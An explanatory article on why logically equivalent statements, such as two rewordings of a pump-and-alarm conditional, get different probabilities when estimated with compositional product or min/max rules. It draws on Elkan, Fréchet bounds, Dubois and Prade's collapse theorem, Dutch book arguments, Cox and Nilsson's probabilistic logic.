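# Why logically equivalent statements can receive different probabilities when they are estimated from their parts

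## How one statement can get two probabilities

In probability theory, two statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances must have the same probability. People and computer programs often break this requirement without noticing, because they seldom know the probability of a complicated statement. They calculate it from the probabilities of the simple statements inside it, using a fixed rule for each of the words "and", "or" and "not". Rewording the complicated statement without changing its meaning can then change the answer, even with the same rules and starting numbers.

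Suppose a pump has a probability of 0.2 of failing tonight, and an alarm has a probability of 0.4 of sounding. Under one common set of rules, the statement "it will not happen that the pump fails and the alarm stays silent" gets a probability of 0.88. Under the same rules, "either the alarm sounds, or the pump keeps working and the alarm stays silent" gets 0.688. Yet the two statements are logically equivalent, because each excludes only the outcome in which the pump fails and the alarm stays silent.

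### Statements and possible worlds

An atomic statement is one whose inner structure isn't used in the calculation. Here, "the pump fails" (A) and "the alarm sounds" (B) are atomic. The connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if" build compound statements from simpler ones. "Or" is always inclusive here, so "A or B" is true when both are. In classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, the truth of a compound depends only on the truth of its parts. For example, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true, and "not A" is true exactly when A is false.

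A truth table shows whether a compound statement is true or false in every possible world. Each row is one possible world, which assigns true or false to every atomic statement, so two atomic statements give four rows. Two compound statements are logically equivalent when they have the same truth value in every row.

| A | B | A and not B | not (A and not B) | not A and not B | B, or (not A and not B) | not A, or B |
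|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | **true** | false | **true** | **true** |
| true | false | true | **false** | false | **false** | **false** |
| false | true | false | **true** | false | **true** | **true** |
| false | false | false | **true** | true | **true** | **true** |

In letters, the two sentences about the pump are "not (A and not B)" and "B, or (not A and not B)". Their columns match each other and the last column, "not A, or B", which is the meaning of "if A then B" in classical logic. This meaning, called the material conditional, is weaker than much everyday use of "if" because it is true whenever the pump keeps working, whether or not the alarm sounds. Elkan (1994), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, chose these two wordings because both restate the material conditional, which makes it natural to swap one for the other when reasoning about a set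 of if-then rules.

### Why equivalent statements must share a probability

A probability distribution gives each possible world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the sum of the weights of the worlds where it is true. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the example of two dice, which have 36 equally probable worlds. Both dice show less than 4 in nine of those worlds, so the probability of that is 9/36, or 1/4. Equivalent statements are true in the same worlds, so they have the same probability.

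The result also follows directly from the axioms of probability. These put every probability between 0 and 1, give probability 1 to whatever is logically certain, and let the probabilities of two statements add up, when the statements exclude each other, to the probability that one or the other is true. It follows that P(not Y) = 1 − P(Y), where P stands for "the probability of". Now let X and Y be equivalent:

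1. X and "not Y" cannot both be true, and one of them must be.
2. So P(X) + P(not Y) = 1.
3. So P(X) + 1 − P(Y) = 1, which means P(X) = P(Y).

The proof is short but easy to get wrong. *Philosophy 5311* (2014), a handout for a course on Bayesian epistemology, gives it line by line because the lecturer had implicitly assumed the conclusion when first attempting the proof in class.

The proof relies on classical logic. The axioms mention what is logically certain or impossible, so probability theory in a sense presupposes classical logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) notes. Someone who uses a different logic may not accept that the two sentences about the pump are equivalent.

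### Why anyone estimates from the parts

Someone who knew the probability of every possible world could calculate a statement's probability by adding up the probabilities of the worlds where it is true, and the wording would make no difference. These probabilities are hard to get because there are so many of them. With n atomic statements there are 2ⁿ possible worlds, and a full distribution takes 2ⁿ − 1 separate numbers (the last one follows because the total is 1). That is three numbers for two statements, 1,023 for ten, and more than a million for twenty.

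Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, a paper from a 1985 conference, found it understandable that the builders of expert systems had avoided this. An expert system is a program that answers questions using rules supplied by a human specialist, who must also be asked for the numbers. Kreinovich and Kosheleva, in *Fuzzy Logic Beyond Traditional “And”-Operations?*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor may weigh a dozen quantities such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure. Even with only four possible values for each, there are 4¹², or more than 16 million, combinations to ask about. Wise (2013), in *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, also lists simplicity, speed and ease of explanation among the reasons researchers preferred other methods. One such method, the certainty-factor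 model, came from MYCIN, a mid-1970s program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. The model became the standard way of managing uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

The shortcut is to ask only for the probabilities of the atomic statements and to compute everything else with compositional rules, which use only the probabilities of the parts. If the two parts have probabilities a and b, the product rules give a·b for "and", a + b − a·b for "or" and 1 − a for "not". The min/max rules also use 1 − a for "not", but take the smaller of a and b for "and" and the larger for "or".

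Multiplying is exactly right when the parts are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other. Two fair coins, for example, both land heads with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Kreinovich and Kosheleva add a reason for multiplying when nobody knows how the parts are related. Many distributions over the four worlds fit a given a and b, and multiplying gives the one with the highest entropy, a measure of the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which world is the actual one. Any other choice would assume more certainty than the expert supplied.

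The min/max rules come from fuzzy logic, where the numbers are degrees of truth (such as how far "Ann is tall" holds), not probabilities. The rules give correct probabilities in one special case, which Wise and Henrion call maximum correlation, where the more probable statement is true in every world where the less probable one is.

The people who designed such rules did consider equivalence. "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so Kreinovich and Kosheleva reason that a rule for "and" should give both the same number, and likewise for "(A and B) and C" and "A and (B and C)". The product and min/max rules do so. They also give equal numbers to "not not A" and A, and to "not (A and B)" and "not A, or not B". Equivalent wordings get different numbers only when some atomic statement occurs more than once in at least one of them, as B does in "B, or (not A and not B)".

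### The example worked through

If A has probability 0.2 and B has probability 0.4, both sets of rules give "not A" a probability of 0.8 and "not B" a probability of 0.6.

| Statement | Product rules | Min/max rules |
|---|---|---|
| A and not B | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.2 |
| **not (A and not B)** | 1 − 0.12 = **0.88** | 1 − 0.2 = **0.8** |
| not A and not B | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6 |
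| **B, or (not A and not B)** | 0.4 + 0.48 − 0.192 = **0.688** | max(0.4, 0.6) = **0.6** |

Other values of a and b also produce a gap. Under the product rules, the two wordings' probabilities differ by b(1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.192 here and is zero only if A is certain to be true or B is certain to be true or false. Under the min/max rules the probabilities sometimes agree, but Elkan showed that they differ whenever a is smaller than b and b is smaller than 0.5. The gap is then b − a, which is 0.2 here. Rounding can't account for differences this large. Kreinovich and Kosheleva remark that hardly any expert could tell a confidence of 0.51 from one of 0.52, but most could tell 0.88 from 0.69.

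Zuo, Turksen and colleagues (1995), in *In Expert Systems, Even If We Fix AND/OR Operations, A Natural Answer*, point out that "if A then B" can also be written as "(A and B), or not A", which gets 0.816 under the product rules. Their general result is that, under these rules, any statement whose probability is not already 0 or 1 has equivalents with probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as one likes. Repeating a statement F, as in "F and F", keeps its meaning but multiplies in its probability again each time. If F starts at 0.88, saying it twice gives about 0.77 and saying it ten times gives 0.28. Denying a string of denials raises the probability instead, so "not (not F and not F)", which also means F, gets 0.986.

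Nobody would write a query that way on purpose, so the result says more about what the rules permit than about how far off a working system would be. The min/max rules are also immune to this particular trick, since the smaller of 0.88 and 0.88 is 0.88. For them Zuo and colleagues proved that two standard wordings always mark the extremes. In the pump example these extremes are 0.6 and 0.8, the very values in the table, so no rewording in terms of "and", "or" and "not" can get outside them. (They went on to propose the whole interval as the system's answer.)

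### What the true probability could be

So far, the two wordings only give different probabilities, and either could be a fair estimate. To tell whether either is, we need to know what a and b determine about a compound statement.

They settle its limits. The worlds where "A and B" is true are all worlds where A is true, and all worlds where B is true, so the probability of "A and B" cannot exceed the smaller of a and b. For the lower limit, start from "A or B". Adding a and b counts the worlds where both are true twice, so P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B). This cannot be more than 1, and hence P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1. It is also at least 0. Altogether:

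- P(A and B) lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).
- P(A or B) lies between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b).

The limits for "or" come from the same equation. "A or B" is true whenever either part is true, so its probability is at least the larger of a and b. It is at most a + b, because the equation only subtracts from that sum.

These limits are much older than expert systems. Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, trace them to Charles Stanhope. Around the start of the nineteenth century, he built a logic machine in which a pane of red glass slid over a grey wooden slide. If three of five pictures hang on the north side of a room and four of the five are portraits, the overlap of glass and wood shows that at least two are portraits on the north side (3/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 2/5). Augustus De Morgan made the same point: if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats,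 some have both. George Boole published a proof for "and" in 1854. In 1935 Maurice Fréchet showed that the limits for both connectives are the narrowest possible when only the probabilities of the parts are known. Since a and b don't determine where within the limits the combined statement's probability falls, no compositional rule can be right in every case.

In the pump example, the parts of "A and not B" have probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, so its probability is between 0 and 0.2. The probability of its negation, "not (A and not B)", is therefore between 0.8 and 1. "B, or (not A and not B)" is true in the same worlds as the negation, so its probability must be in that range too. The estimates from "not (A and not B)", 0.88 and 0.8, are within the range, but those from "B, or (not A and not B)", 0.688 and 0.6, are too low to be possible.

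Going back to the four worlds makes it plain how far outside they are. Let x be the probability that the pump fails and the alarm sounds. Because A has 0.2 in total and B has 0.4, the other weights follow:

- The pump fails and the alarm stays silent: 0.2 − x.
- The pump works and the alarm sounds: 0.4 − x.
- The pump works and the alarm stays silent: 0.4 + x.

Both sentences are true in every world except the one with weight 0.2 − x, so each has probability 0.8 + x. If the pump and the alarm are independent, x is 0.08 and the probability is 0.88. If the alarm never sounds when the pump fails, x is 0 and the probability is 0.8. A probability of 0.688 would require x to be −0.112, and 0.6 would require −0.2. Probabilities can't be negative, so neither number can be correct, whatever one believes about how the pump and the alarm are connected.

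## Why the probabilities of the parts do not fix the probability of the whole

Suppose A is the statement that a fair coin will land heads. Then A and "not A" each have probability 1/2. "A and A" means the same as A, so its probability is also 1/2, while "A and not A" can't be true, so its probability is 0. A compositional rule for "and" has the same inputs in both cases, 1/2 and 1/2, so it must give the same output for both and get at least one wrong. Multiplying the inputs gives 1/4, which is wrong for both. Taking the smaller input gives 1/2, which is right only for "A and A". "Or" has the same problem, since "A or A" has probability 1/2 and "A or not A" has probability 1.

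Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, commenting on Elkan's article, gave the example of a plane crash in which nobody knows whether a passenger, John Doe, survived. "John Doe is alive" and "John Doe is dead" each get 0.5. The min/max rules then give 0.5 to "John Doe is both dead and alive", which even someone with no information about the crash would know is impossible.

### The collapse to true and false

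The coin rules out a compositional rule for probability. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, argue that the problem extends to other ways of putting numbers on statements, at least when the statements obey classical logic. According to their theorem, an earlier version of which Elkan quotes, a system that is compositional and gives equivalent statements the same number must give every statement either 0 or 1.

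The result depends on its conditions. Here is a set that is enough for a short proof:

1. Equivalent statements get the same number.
2. A logically certain statement gets 1, and a logically impossible one gets 0.
3. One fixed rule, f, computes the number for "X and Y" from the numbers for X and Y. Another, g, does so for "X or Y".
4. Raising an input never lowers the output of f or g. This condition is monotonicity.

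Let x and y be the numbers for any two statements X and Y, with x no larger than y.

1. "X and X" is equivalent to X, so f(x, x) = x.
2. Joining X by "and" to something certain also leaves it equivalent to X, so f(x, 1) = x.
3. Since y lies between x and 1, monotonicity puts f(x, y) between f(x, x) and f(x, 1). Both of these are x, so f(x, y) = x. The rule for "and" must be the minimum.
4. Likewise, g(y, y) = y, and g(0, y) = y because joining Y by "or" to something impossible changes nothing. Since x lies between 0 and y, g(x, y) = y. The rule for "or" must be the maximum.
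5. "X or not X" is certain (the law of excluded middle), so the larger of the numbers for X and "not X" is 1. "X and not X" is impossible, so the smaller is 0. Hence X itself has either 1 or 0.

The proof never uses a rule for "not", so replacing 1 − a with something else wouldn't help.

It also shows where each familiar set of rules fails. The product rules fail at the first step, because repeating a statement lowers its number. The min/max rules pass that step but fail at the last one, because they give "the pump fails or it doesn't" max(0.2, 0.8) = 0.8 instead of 1. Elkan found a similar collapse for the min/max rules using only the equivalence in the pump example.

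No gentler kind of multiplication would pass the first step either. Zuo and colleagues cite a 1961 theorem by Berthold Schweizer and Abe Sklar about "and" rules that are continuous and strictly increasing, and whose results don't depend on the order or grouping of the parts. Every such rule converts the probabilities a and b to new numbers, multiplies them, and converts the result back. One example is ab/(a + b − ab). It lowers the probability of a repeated statement less than ordinary multiplication does, but it still turns 1/2 into 1/3.

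### Why monotonicity matters

Without monotonicity, the theorem is false. Suppose the four possible worlds have these probabilities:

- The pump fails and the alarm sounds: 1/15.
- The pump fails and the alarm stays silent: 2/15.
- The pump works and the alarm sounds: 4/15.
- The pump works and the alarm stays silent: 8/15.

There are sixteen ways to choose some, all or none of these worlds, and each gives a statement that is not equivalent to any of the others. These sixteen statements all have different probabilities, from 0 to 15/15. For example, only "the pump fails" and statements equivalent to it have probability 3/15. The probabilities of X and Y therefore determine X and Y up to equivalence, and so determine the probability of "X and Y". The other conditions all hold, and most of the probabilities are neither 0 nor 1.

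This rule is compositional in name only, because it is a lookup table with 256 entries in which the numbers serve as labels for the statements. Nobody could fill it in without already knowing the probability of every world, which the shortcut was meant to avoid, and a different distribution would need a different table. The outputs also change erratically with the inputs. "The pump fails" (3/15) and "the alarm sounds" (5/15) combine to give 1/15, but if the second input rises to 8/15, the output drops to 0, because 8/15 is the probability of "the pump works and the alarm stays silent".

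As Elkan quotes it, Dubois and Prade's theorem requires continuous connectives, in a sense their paper defines, and a finite number of inequivalent statements. Continuity in the ordinary sense can't be enough by itself, because the lookup table has finitely many entries and some continuous function passes through all of them.

### What can still be computed from the parts

Probability is compositional for "not", but for "and" and "or" the parts only set limits.

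Other measures of uncertainty are compositional for other connectives. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, introduced possibility theory in 1978. It gives each world a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (completely allowed). At least one world must get 1, but the numbers need not add up to 1. *Possibilistic logic*, by Dubois, Lang and Prade, defines two measures from these numbers. The possibility of a statement is the highest number among the worlds where it is true. Its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, and expresses how certain the evidence makes it.

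The highest number among the worlds where "A or B" is true is the higher of the maximum for A and the maximum for B, so possibility is compositional for "or". Necessity is compositional for "and", because "A and B" is false exactly when "not A or not B" is true.

| Measure | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | exactly 1 − P(A) | limits only | limits only |
| Possibility | 1 if A has less than 1, otherwise undetermined | at most the smaller | exactly the larger |
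| Necessity | 0 if A has more than 0, otherwise undetermined | exactly the smaller | at least the larger |

In the plane crash example, nothing is known, so "alive" and "dead" each have possibility 1 and necessity 0. "Alive and dead" has possibility 0, although both parts have possibility 1. "Alive or dead" has necessity 1, although both parts have necessity 0.

Dubois and Prade (1988), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, corrected a specialist's mistake on this point. Peter Cheeseman, a defender of probability in artificial intelligence, had written that possibility theory takes the minimum for "and", but this holds only in special cases, such as when the two statements concern variables that don't interact. Requiring both the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" is inconsistent as soon as anything is uncertain. Dubois and Prade also examined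 an almost compositional calculus and found that it could express too little to be useful.

*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* finds the same difficulty in classical logic, even without numbers, when the question is what someone believes rather than what is true. A person waiting for news of a man who was in a crash may believe neither "he is alive" nor "he is dead", yet still believe "he is alive or he is dead" and not believe "he is alive or he is alive". So knowing that neither part of an "or" statement is believed does not settle whether the whole statement is believed.

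Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician and one of the founders of the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, warned against treating a probability as a truth value between true and false. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets credit him with the point in their reply to Elkan, citing a paper he gave in Paris in 1935. Baratgin, in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, identifies the occasion as the First Congress for the Unity of Science. John Doe is either alive or dead, and a probability of 0.5 that he is alive describes somebody's ignorance of which it is. De Finetti did accept extra truth values, and proposed one himself, "null", for conditionals whose "if" part turns out to be false. Dubois, Prade and Smets complain that most artificial intelligence researchers had forgotten his distinction between truth and uncertainty.

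### Where the calculation goes wrong

The product rules give the exact probability of a compound statement when its atomic statements are independent and each occurs only once. Any two parts joined by "and" or "or" then have no atomic statement in common, so they are independent and multiplying is correct. The rule for "not" is always correct as well, so every step is exact, however long the statement is.

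Independence here has to hold among all the atomic statements together, not just between pairs. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of the statements "the first lands heads", "the second lands heads" and "the coins match" are independent. But all three are true with probability 1/4, whereas multiplying their individual probabilities gives 1/8.

"Not (A and not B)" mentions A and B once each, so if the pump and the alarm are independent, 0.88 is exactly right. "B, or (not A and not B)" mentions B twice, and the error enters at the last step. The probabilities of its two parts, 0.4 for B and 0.48 for "not A and not B", are correct. The parts can't both be true, because the alarm sounds in the first and stays silent in the second, so their probabilities should be added, which gives 0.88 again. The product rule for "or" also subtracts 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 to correct for worlds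 where both parts are true, although there are no such worlds. That subtraction accounts for the whole gap between 0.88 and 0.688.

The min/max rules go wrong differently, by relying on incompatible assumptions from one step to the next:

- Giving "A and not B" a probability of 0.2 is correct only if the alarm never sounds when the pump fails.
- Giving "not A and not B" a probability of 0.6 is correct only if the alarm always sounds when the pump fails.
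- Taking the larger of 0.4 and 0.6 for "B, or (not A and not B)" is correct only if the alarm sounds solely in worlds where it is silent.

If a statement mentions each atomic statement only once, both sets of rules give it at least a possible probability. The two parts joined at each step then have no atomic statement in common, so the given probabilities leave open how often both parts are true together. Some distribution will therefore match the rule's result, as long as that result stays within the limits for "and" and "or". This is why "not (A and not B)" got a possible probability under both sets of rules (0.88 and 0.8), while "B, or (not A and not B)", which mentions B twice, got an impossible one under both.

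Counting letters doesn't always reveal a repetition. If a program stores "John Doe is alive" and "John Doe is dead" as separate atomic statements, each with probability 0.5, no letter occurs twice in "A and B", but the product rule still gives this impossible combination a probability of 0.25. One part can also imply another. Dubois and Prade mention a race in which one statement is that horse number 4 wins and another is that an even-numbered horse wins. With eight equally good horses, these have probabilities 1/8 and 1/2. Both are true whenever number 4 wins, so the probability that both are true is 1/8, but multiplying gives 1/16.

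Most related statements make each other more or less probable without implying or excluding each other. An alarm is presumably there to detect failures, so it was strange to assume that it sounds independently of them. Suppose it sounds in 90 per cent of failures. Then the pump fails in silence with probability 0.02, and both wordings have a true probability of 0.98. The estimate of 0.88 is now wrong too, although each atomic statement occurs once and 0.88 is within the possible range. Comparing wordings would not reveal this error, because the estimate from a single wording can be wrong even when no other estimate contradicts it.

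Elkan gives an example in which knowledge of the subject matters. A melon has evidence of strength 0.5 for being red inside and 0.8 for being green outside, and a watermelon is by definition both. Elkan argues that the two signs reinforce each other, so the evidence for a watermelon should be stronger than the 0.5 given by taking the minimum. But if the numbers are probabilities, the result can't exceed 0.5, because, as Dubois, Prade and Smets point out, "both" can never be more probable than either part. Correlation between the signs can only raise the probability from the 0.4 given by multiplying to at most 0.5. Elkan's broader complaint still holds, because a fixed rule gives the same result for the same two numbers whether or not the signs usually go together.

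B. Chandrasekaran, another commentator on Elkan's article, had encountered the same problem while building programs for medical diagnosis in the 1980s. A fixed rule must combine any two symptoms in the same way, whatever the disease. But the experts his group studied combined symptoms differently in different contexts, so the group abandoned general rules and recorded how the experts did it in each context.

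### Better inputs do not remove the gap

Experts' probabilities are rarely accurate, so errors in them are a possible explanation for the disagreement between wordings. The table shows how an error of 0.05 in either input changes the results under the product rules.

| Probability of A | Probability of B | not (A and not B) | B, or (not A and not B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.880 | 0.688 |
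| 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.910 | 0.706 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.850 | 0.670 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.870 | 0.688 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.890 | 0.692 |

No change here is larger than 0.03, whereas changing the wording changes the result by 0.192. If both inputs may be off by 0.05 at once, "not (A and not B)" ranges from about 0.84 to 0.92, and "B, or (not A and not B)" ranges from about 0.67 to 0.71, so the ranges don't overlap. The pump's probability alone would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.52 to bring the first wording down to 0.688.

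Under the min/max rules, an error of 0.05 in the probability of A changes the probability of "not (A and not B)" by 0.05 and leaves the other wording, "B, or (not A and not B)", at 0.6. An error in the probability of B changes only the second wording, and in an odd direction. If the probability that the alarm sounds rises from 0.4 to 0.45, the probability of the second wording falls from 0.6 to 0.55, even though that statement is true whenever the alarm sounds.

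More data would reduce the errors in the inputs. But even if engineers had watched the pump and the alarm for a million nights and established 0.2 and 0.4 beyond doubt, the product rules would still give 0.88 for one wording and 0.688 for the other. The engineers would also need a third number, the share of those nights on which the pump failed and the alarm sounded.

Varying the inputs, a common way to check a calculation, wouldn't expose the problem either. In the table, the estimate from "B, or (not A and not B)" always changes less than the one from "not (A and not B)", so it would seem more reliable, even though the statement cannot have a probability of 0.688.

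## The view that the difference is a mistake in calculation

Probabilists hold that a person's degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. To them, if two logically equivalent statements receive probabilities of 0.88 and 0.688, someone has miscalculated. On this view, a probability belongs to a statement's meaning, regardless of its wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the received view is that people believe propositions, understood as sets of possible worlds.

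The connectives then apply to sets of worlds, before any probabilities are assigned. In the standard framework, as in *Uncertain Interpretation* (2025), each atomic statement stands for a set of worlds, "not" takes all the other worlds, and "and" takes the worlds that two sets share. Both sentences about the pump stand for the same set, which contains every world except the one where the pump fails in silence, so they have the same probability.

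Someone could accept all this about sets and still ask why an engineer's or a program's probability estimates have to be consistent with it.

### A guaranteed loss

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti answered with an argument about bets. Suppose an engineer uses the product rules and treats each result as the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, meaning that she would either buy or sell the bet at that price. A bookmaker sells her a bet on "not (A and not B)" for $0.88 and buys a bet on "B, or (not A and not B)" from her for $0.688. Because the two statements are equivalent, the payouts cancel and she loses $0.192 whether the statements are true or false.

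| | Pump fails, alarm silent | Any other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| She pays for the first bet | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| She receives for the second bet | +0.688 | +0.688 |
| She collects on the first bet | 0 | +1 |
| She pays out on the second bet | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | **−0.192** | **−0.192** |

She owes on one bet whatever she collects on the other, so she loses 19.2 cents regardless of what happens that night. Under the min/max rules, her prices would be $0.80 and $0.60, and she would lose 20 cents.

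Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology gives a simpler example, in which someone assigns probability 0.51 to a statement and 0.51 to its negation. That person will pay $1.02 for two bets that together return $1.

A firm can incur this loss even if it has no taste for gambling. For example, an insurance policy might pay $1,000 if the pump fails in silence. A department that works from the first wording would give this a probability of 0.12 and sell the policy for $120, while one that works from the second would give it 0.312 and pay $312. An outsider could buy the policy from the first department and sell it to the second, taking $192 from the firm at no risk.

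The engineer would still lose money if she gave both wordings the average probability, 0.784. The bookmaker could no longer profit from a difference between the wordings, but she also thinks that the pump will keep working with probability 0.8, and both wordings are true whenever it does. So the bookmaker sells her a bet on "the pump keeps working" for $0.80 and buys a bet on either wording from her for $0.784. She loses at least 1.6 cents whatever happens, and another dollar if the pump fails and the alarm sounds. If she keeps the estimate of 0.688, the same pair of bets loses her at least 11.2 cents, without any use of the first wording. The estimate of 0.688 therefore conflicts with the engineer's own starting numbers, and the disagreement between the two wordings results from that conflict.

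In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument based on accuracy instead of money. One common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If both wordings are true, the engineer's probabilities of 0.88 and 0.688 have a total inaccuracy of 0.112, compared with 0.093 for giving 0.784 to both. If both are false, the totals are 1.248 and 1.229. Giving 0.784 to both is more accurate by the same amount either way, so the engineer can know that her pair is worse without knowing anything about pumps.

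### Agreement as an axiom

In 1946, the American physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without using bets. He assumed that plausibility can be measured by a number, that the plausibility of "not X" depends only on that of X, and that the plausibility of "X and Y" depends only on that of X and that of Y *supposing that X is true*. He also required equivalent statements to have equal plausibility, so two correct ways of reaching the same conclusion must agree. For example, "X and Y and Z" must get the same plausibility whether one joins X and Y first or Y and Z first. Given some smoothness, the only rule for "and" that always meets this requirement is multiplication, apart from changes of scale.

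The second part of a conjunction has to be estimated supposing that the first part is true. For a fair coin, this correctly gives "heads and heads" a probability of 1/2 × 1, because heads is certain supposing heads, and "heads and not heads" a probability of 1/2 × 0.

Cox's rules also give the two pump sentences the same probability, even for someone who doesn't know how the pump and the alarm are connected. Let q be the probability that the pump fails given that the alarm stays silent. The alarm stays silent with probability 0.6.

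- "A and not B" has probability 0.6q, so "not (A and not B)" has 1 − 0.6q.
- "Not A and not B" has probability 0.6(1 − q). It excludes B, so "B, or (not A and not B)" has 0.4 + 0.6(1 − q), which is also 1 − 0.6q.

If the pump and the alarm are independent, q is 0.2 and both are 0.88.

However, Cox's argument is circular as a defence of equal probabilities, because it assumes that equivalent statements are equally plausible. It shows which rules people must use if they already want their calculations to agree. It also assumes classical logic and that a single number can express a plausibility, which supporters of using ranges instead deny. Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 that the theorem can fail when the number of possible worlds is finite, so the proof also requires enough statements with different plausibilities.

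### Adding up the possible worlds

Probabilists correct this mistake by assigning a probability, or weight, to each world and using the connectives only to select worlds. If the atomic statements are independent, multiplying gives the weight of each world. For example, the probability that the pump fails and the alarm sounds is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Each row of the table lists the weights of the worlds where a statement is true.

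| Statement | Fails, sounds | Fails, silent | Works, sounds | Works, silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and not B | – | 0.12 | – | – | 0.12 |
| **not (A and not B)** | 0.08 | – | 0.32 | 0.48 | **0.88** |
| B | 0.08 | – | 0.32 | – | 0.40 |
| not A and not B | – | – | – | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| **B, or (not A and not B)** | 0.08 | – | 0.32 | 0.48 | **0.88** |

The starting numbers and the assumption of independence are the same as before. The difference is in the last row, where "or" merges two sets of worlds and counts each world once, so the result needs no correction for overlap.

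Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, made this into a general method for artificial intelligence. He starts from a list of sentences and finds every combination of true and false that they could have together. To do this, he draws a tree that branches on each sentence in turn, and he closes a branch as soon as it contains a contradiction. A list with A, B and the two wordings has 16 combinations, but only four are consistent, one for each possible world. Every branch that makes one wording true and the other false closes.

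The surviving combinations form a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each sentence and a column for each kind of world. Nilsson writes the calculation as Π = VP, where V is this grid, P lists the probabilities of the worlds and Π lists the probabilities of the sentences. Both wordings have the row 1, 0, 1, 1, so multiplying by P gives them the same probability, whatever values P contains.

The grid also yields exact relations between sentences. One, from Nilsson, is that the probability of Q equals the probability of "if P then Q" plus that of "if not P then Q", minus 1. Assuming independence, "if the pump fails, the alarm sounds" has probability 0.88 and "if the pump works, the alarm sounds" has probability 0.52. The relation then gives 0.88 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.40, the correct probability that the alarm sounds. Using 0.688 instead of 0.88 would give 0.208, about half the engineer's starting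 value.

Experts supply probabilities that no assignment of probabilities to possible worlds can match. Nilsson suggested adjusting them to a nearby consistent set, and changing the probabilities that came from a program's user more readily than those from the expert. He also called the probability of a sentence its "truth value". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Reichenbach thought of probabilities as generalised truth values, while Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams objected that probability is not compositional. The term causes no errors in Nilsson's system, because he never computes the probability of a compound sentence from only its connective and the probabilities of its parts.

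### Numbers on formulas and numbers on worlds

Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, contrasted what he called extensional and intensional systems. An extensional system assigns a number to each formula and combines the numbers using a function that depends on the connective. An intensional system assigns numbers to sets of possible worlds. Pearl thought extensional systems were convenient to compute with but "semantically sloppy", and intensional ones were clear in meaning but "computationally clumsy" (summing over worlds can take a very long time).

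A system can use probabilities and still be extensional. Pearl's example is PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration. MUNIN, which diagnoses muscle and nerve disorders, uses probabilities intensionally. The product rules are extensional, like PROSPECTOR, because they treat probabilities as if they were truth values.

Pearl explained why that fails by asking what the numbers stand for. A rule such as "birds fly" has exceptions that nobody can list, and its number summarises them. If the rules "if A then C" and "if B then C" both have exceptions, the form of "if A and B then C" does not show how the two sets of exceptions interact. In logic, a program can derive a result, store it and never return to the steps that led there, but under uncertainty this is safe only with strong assumptions of independence. The pump example has this fault. The engineer reduces "not A and not B" to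 0.48 and stores only the number, which does not record that the alarm is silent in all of those worlds, a fact needed for the next step.

David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz worked out what such independence would require for the certainty factors of MYCIN. A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 attached to a rule "if E then H", and it measures how much the evidence E changes belief in the hypothesis H. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013), a paper from a 1986 workshop, distinguishes two properties that builders of expert systems had confused. One can add or delete any rule without rewriting the others, but the remaining rules don't always still hold afterwards. A rule that is certain still holds, because if E proves H, no further evidence can undo the proof, but an uncertain rule may not, because the effect of uncertain evidence usually depends on what else one knows.

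Their example uses three urns. The first holds a white ball and a black ball, the second two white balls, and the third two black balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each back before the next draw. The problem is to work out how much, if at all, drawing a black ball should change the belief that this is the mixed urn.

- On the first draw, nothing. The probability was 1/3 and remains 1/3, because the all-white urn drops out while the all-black urn gains.
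- After a white ball, it settles the matter. Only the mixed urn can produce both colours.

So the rule "if black, then the mixed urn" needs a certainty factor of 0 in one case and 1 in the other, but it can hold only one number. Heckerman and Horvitz state that, in general, a fixed number is right only if the new evidence is independent of the earlier evidence, both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false. With three or more competing hypotheses and several pieces of evidence, this condition cannot hold, because "not the mixed urn" covers several possibilities whose relative probabilities change with every draw.

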